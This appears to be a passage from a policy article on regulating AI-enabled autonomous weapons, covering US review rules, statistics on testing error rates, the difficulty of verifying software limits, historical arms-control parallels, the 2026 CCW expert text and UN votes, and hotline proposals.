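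Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and once before the military fields them. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks. Weapons that attack only targets chosen by a person are also exempt, as long as uncrewed ones do not start choosing their own targets when they lose contact with their operators. Designers must also test the software under realistic conditions and retest it after changes.

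The directive slows adoption, but officials can get around it. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Because the directive is department policy, not law, the waiver board in Hegseth's AI strategy could also set it aside. Until the end of 2029, Congress requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which give legislators some information about both. Rivals can read the directive, but they can't see the reviews. An assessor should find out whether officials have waived or amended any part of the directive for the weapon in question.

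Showing that a weapon's errors are rare is expensive because it takes many tests. To be 95 per cent confident that a drone attacks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 flights, a buyer needs about 3,000 test flights with no wrong attacks. After 100 clean flights, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. Unarmed drones can make these flights cheaply, but the calculation is valid only if test conditions resemble those in which the army will use the weapon. At the September talks, one delegation asked states to put the word "realistic" back into a passage on simulation, according to another United Nations transcript.

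The delay caused by testing may be a bigger drawback than the price of the test flights. If jammers make a drone obsolete after three months, an army that spends two months testing it gets one month of use, while an army that spends a week gets almost three. A standing test range and a fixed set of repeat tests would therefore do more for safety than a long review that commanders have good reason to avoid. In May 2025, however, Hegseth ordered the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office cut roughly in half.

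Contracts can also change what manufacturers try to achieve. These two invented drones perform equally well by one measure and very differently by another:

| Drone | Reaches the selected object under jamming | Selected object is a lawful target | Correct hits per 100 flights | Wrong hits per 100 flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 72 | 18 |
| B | 75% | 96% | 72 | 3 |

A buyer who pays for resistance to jamming will choose A, but one who awards a point for each correct hit and deducts three for each wrong one will give A 18 points and B 63. The army loses no correct hits by choosing B, so it has reason to prefer B even without assurance that the enemy will do the same.

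The same approach works for decision-support systems. Before a trial, the buyer could plant 50 civilian buildings with outdated military labels in the target list, then pay for speed only if the software and its users catch nearly all of them. The trial would measure the failure that officials described after the strike on the school in Minab.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Limits on autonomy may be harder to verify than limits on missiles. Inspectors could count the missiles that the US and the Soviet Union destroyed under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons, because missiles are large and take time to replace. But a supervised drone may differ from an autonomous one by only a few lines of code. For example, an update that removed the need for the pilot's confirmation from Helsing's HX-2 would make it autonomous without changing its appearance.

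Sampling can't rule out changes made after an inspection. Suppose a state has 1,000 drones and has secretly altered 50 of them. Inspectors who examine 60 at random have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone. But if the state waits until they leave and then updates all 1,000 overnight, their accurate result no longer applies.

It is also hard to prove that software has been destroyed. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' talks in Geneva, would have let states keep a minimum quantity of otherwise forbidden autonomous weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. Similar exceptions for mines do little harm because the number kept is fixed, but a state could use a single copy of the software to convert every compatible drone into a forbidden weapon.

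Governments don't want foreigners to read their code, since it could reveal how to defeat the weapon. Turkey stated for the record on 4 September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. An inspector can check a program without reading its code by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short string calculated from the whole program, with that of a version both sides have watched in tests. If the fingerprints match, the program is the same. But the inspector has to trust the equipment that reads the fingerprint, and the owner can still install different software later.

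Some things remain possible to check:

- Wreckage shows whether a drone had any means of contact, as it did for the Russian drones in Ukraine.
- A joint demonstration can show that a weapon turns back on command or disarms itself on time, though only for the version on display.
- Staffing gives a rough indication. A unit that flies 1,000 drones at once with 20 operators can't be steering each one.
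- Tamper-resistant logs can show who approved an attack and when the link failed, if the owner agrees to release them after an incident.

These checks are better for finding out what happened than for guaranteeing what will happen. They help most when a state wants to show that it is keeping a limit, and least when a state is determined to hide a violation until a war.

### Mines, lasers and submarines

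States agreed on a self-deactivation rule long before computers existed. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. Some campaigners now want a very similar rule for drones.

A 1996 CCW protocol set more exact limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

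A limit on how long a weapon stays active also benefits the army using it, which may want to cross the same ground later. When the US decided in 2024 to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, officials stressed that the mines become inert when their batteries run out. A manufacturer can test this mechanism on samples. A drone that waits beside a road could have a similar limit at little cost.

The complete ban on anti-personnel mines has proved harder to keep. Most countries joined the Ottawa treaty of 1997, but the US, Russia and China did not. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) decided to leave. They had been willing to give up these mines when Europe was quieter, but changed their minds when they felt threatened.

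The ban on blinding lasers has lasted better. States adopted it as a CCW protocol in 1995, when a Chinese company had just begun to market such a weapon but no army relied on one. It forbids lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness but still allows rangefinders and targeting lasers. Soldiers had other ways to stop an enemy, and the thought of thousands of blinded veterans repelled governments. Few of these conditions hold for AI drones, which armies already use in large numbers and value highly. Autonomous weapons designed to hunt people may be the closest parallel, because few armies openly depend on them yet.

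The submarine rules failed because they took away what made the weapon useful. Under a 1936 protocol, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. To comply, the submarine usually had to surface, where an armed merchant ship could sink it and any ship with a radio could call for help. Germany accepted the protocol, but on the first day of its war with Britain in 1939, a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning, killing more than 100 people. The submarine's commander apparently mistook the liner for an armed ship. The US ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

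A rule that every drone must keep a constant radio link would probably fail for the same reason, since any enemy with a jammer could then defeat the drones. Rules about what a drone may attack, how long it may search and whether it may pick a new target after losing contact would preserve more of its military value, so they are more likely to last through a war.

### The text that experts agreed in September 2026

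Informal expert talks on autonomous weapons under the CCW began in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of government experts later took over. It met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on its latest text, which it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026.

Robert in den Bosch, the group's Dutch chair, summarised its text at a preparatory meeting, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that the laws of war apply, and requires control and human judgement. It also covers responsibility for a weapon's use and ways to reduce risk throughout its life. It does not settle whether any future agreement would be binding.

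Much of the dispute was about what "control" means. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair had asked whether people could exercise it indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. Israel objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because readers might think it meant continuous supervision, and the group changed it to "control and human judgment". The ICRC agreed that the law doesn't always demand direct control over the weapon, but held that people must control the weapon's effects in each attack.

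The group also argued about how firm the practical limits should be. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists draft measures under which only a person could change the weapon's targets and mission limits, and people could deactivate it. The ICRC considered these measures a minimum and pointed out that they set no maximum area or duration. Canada replied that they were not obligations and that states need not apply all of them. Under either reading, a drone could comply whether it searches for 30 minutes or a day, if its users could anticipate and limit the effects.

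The ICRC had supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations, although the draft did not ban targeting people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. The text then changed further, and Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the US among the states that weakened the text.

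The definition is stronger than the one in the laser ban because, as the chair recorded, it depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A manufacturer therefore can't escape it by marketing a drone's ability to pick its own targets as a guidance aid. But it is hard to decide whether a drone that has the necessary computer and lacks only the software should count as capable. Counting such drones would cover a huge number of ordinary ones, while excluding them would let a state convert its whole stock with a software update just before a war.

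The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves. The definition covers a drone sent to find any truck on a road, but apparently not one sent against a particular formation in which software picks the vehicle. The strike in Zaporizhzhia is hard to classify because the answer depends on whether the operator had identified the tanks at that station or only a place to search.

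### The vote and the conference

On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, called on states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* gives the vote as 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The US, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers. The official record for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) shows a vote of 164 to 6, with seven abstentions, the year before, so support was already very broad and barely changed.

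The General Assembly can't bind states by such a vote, and the CCW's 128 members decide by consensus. Their review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to the negotiations on binding rules that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. The conference agreed instead that states would "elaborate" an instrument, the word quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

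The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, but the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

The main positions were:

| Party | What it wants |
|---|---|
| ICRC | A binding agreement soon, with bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limits on the rest |
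| Treaty supporters | Negotiations on binding rules, using the experts' text as a starting point |
| United States | A five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, which it proposed in October |
| Russia | More discussion within the CCW and no additional bans or restrictions |
| China | Further development of rules, and binding ones "when conditions have matured" |

The number of states that support a treaty depends on what they are asked to support. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries at the conference wanted binding rules fairly soon. Far more, 163, voted for negotiations in October, so some governments evidently support an instrument more readily than a binding one.

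Russia argued in September that existing law already applies to these weapons, that they could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It led the opposition at the conference. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, citing The Guardian, reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said American delegates had sought consensus. Like Russia, the US still would not commit to a binding treaty.

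Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, as Russia says, but it doesn't specify how long a drone may search or whether it may pick a new target without a communications link. Specific rules would make a breach easier to recognise. Austria also doubts that two more years of discussion will resolve disagreements that remain after the last three. At KrattWorks' pace of one redesign every three months, a manufacturer could redesign its drone eight times in those two years.

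Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Anews mentions the General Assembly as a possible forum. Such a treaty would not bind the US or Russia, two of the states whose choices matter most in the competition. It could still restrict exports by its members, make some manufacturers reluctant to build weapons that target people, and give soldiers from different countries a common standard. The mine treaty suggests that these effects are real but can weaken when members feel threatened.

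A treaty based on the current text would also be hard to verify, because its main requirements concern software and human judgement. Binding rules may still be worth having without good inspection, particularly rules that states can follow without giving up much, but they would do less to reassure a government that fears a secret arsenal.

### Hotlines and advance notice

Rivals that won't limit their weapons may still agree to talk about accidents. The US and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they agreed on rules for encounters between their navies, including a ban on simulated attacks on each other's ships. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. These agreements didn't require either country to give up a weapon, and each country could see whether the other complied.

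A similar agreement could require notice before autonomous vessels or aircraft patrol near a rival's forces. The notice could give the area and dates, a signal that identifies the machines, and the office that can order them to withdraw. It would not reveal the targeting software. In peacetime the burden would be modest, and the rival could check the notice against its own radar data. In a war, neither side would want to announce where its drones are.

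A hotline also works only if both sides are willing to use it. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. According to Antena 3, the US said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed human control of autonomous weapons in the week of the Geneva conference. Talks between leaders help, but officers need a practised routine to follow when they have just lost a ship.

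Even a good hotline is too slow to interrupt machines that react within seconds, so it would work best combined with a limit built into the weapons. Suppose two rivals each have ten drones on patrol, and each drone may fire one shot in self-defence before a person must approve another. The drones could then exchange at most 20 shots before officers had to decide whether to continue.
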